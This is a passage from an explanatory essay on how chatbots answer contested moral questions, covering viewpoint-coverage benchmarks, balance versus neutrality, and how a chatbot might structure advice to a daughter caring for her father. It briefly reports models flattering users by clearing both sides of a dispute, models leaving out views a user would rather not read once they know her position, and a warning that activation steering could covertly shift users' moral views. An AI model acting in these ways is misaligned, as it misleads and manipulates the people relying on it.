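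The rules are statements of intent, and the evidence of what models do is less encouraging. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the eight models in the benchmark, covered about as little of the range of views as the others. On one question about carbon emissions, its reply made the minority who wanted to balance regulation against the economy feel represented, but not the majority who wanted more regulation. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied only the majority. The study's Claude model, 3.7 Sonnet, came out almost a year before the constitution, so its score cannot show whether Anthropic's rules work. In Klem and Peters's test, newer models from both companies often cleared both sides of the same quarrel of blame, which is closer to agreeableness than to even-handedness.

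Outsiders also cannot check a model's moral leanings just by reading its instructions. Developers can alter a model's answers by adjusting its internal calculations as it runs, a technique called activation steering. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) warns that someone could use steering to influence users' moral views without leaving a trace in the prompt.

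Balance and neutrality can also conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores for viewpoint coverage with people's ratings of the models' political slant from an earlier study. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). With only seven models, a correlation of that size would arise by chance more than a third of the time, so the pattern may not be real. Still, a bland reply can seem neutral because it leaves out every view that might annoy somebody.

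Even a complete and balanced reply can imply a moral position. Suppose a daughter whose family regards care for parents as an absolute duty asks a chatbot what she should do, and it presents that duty alongside two alternatives, with the merits of each. This implies that the choice is hers, which her family denies. If millions of people read replies like this, they may still disagree about what they owe their parents but come to agree that such questions are matters of personal preference. Surveys that ask only for people's moral verdicts would not detect that change. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues admit a related bias in CONSIDER, which assumes the value that liberal societies place on individual autonomy and open debate. It assesses users' "epistemic humility" partly by how far they acknowledge uncertainty, so a person with firm religious convictions might score poorly because of them.

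Describing several views on a moral question can suggest that the question is open. No reply avoids this problem entirely, because declining to answer and giving a verdict also convey an attitude to the question. A chatbot can reduce the problem by including the view that the question is not open, and by presenting that view as the people who hold it would.

### Combining the replies

A single conversation can use several of the six replies, and the order matters. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, when people had their own idea before the model contributed, their ideas kept most of their variety. That suggests the chatbot should ask the daughter what she thinks, and why, before showing her any list. It could then explain what the law allows and what is known about her father's condition, and describe the views she hasn't mentioned. If she still wants a verdict, it could give one that follows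 from values she has stated, and tell her which change in those values would reverse it. If she proposes something like sedating him to stop him objecting, it should say plainly that this is wrong.

The opening question is the weak point because once the daughter reveals her view, the chatbot may leave out whatever she would rather not read, as Mundada and colleagues found. A developer could guard against this by having the model write its list of views before it sees hers and show her the list afterwards.

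A harder problem is that many people want an answer, not a conversation. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai observe that inspiration machines go against the usual purpose of digital assistants, which is to make choices easier. A daughter who has been up half the night with her father may have no patience for a chatbot that asks what she means by respect. If one company's chatbot keeps asking her questions and another's tells her what to do, she may well choose the second, and so may everyone else in her position.
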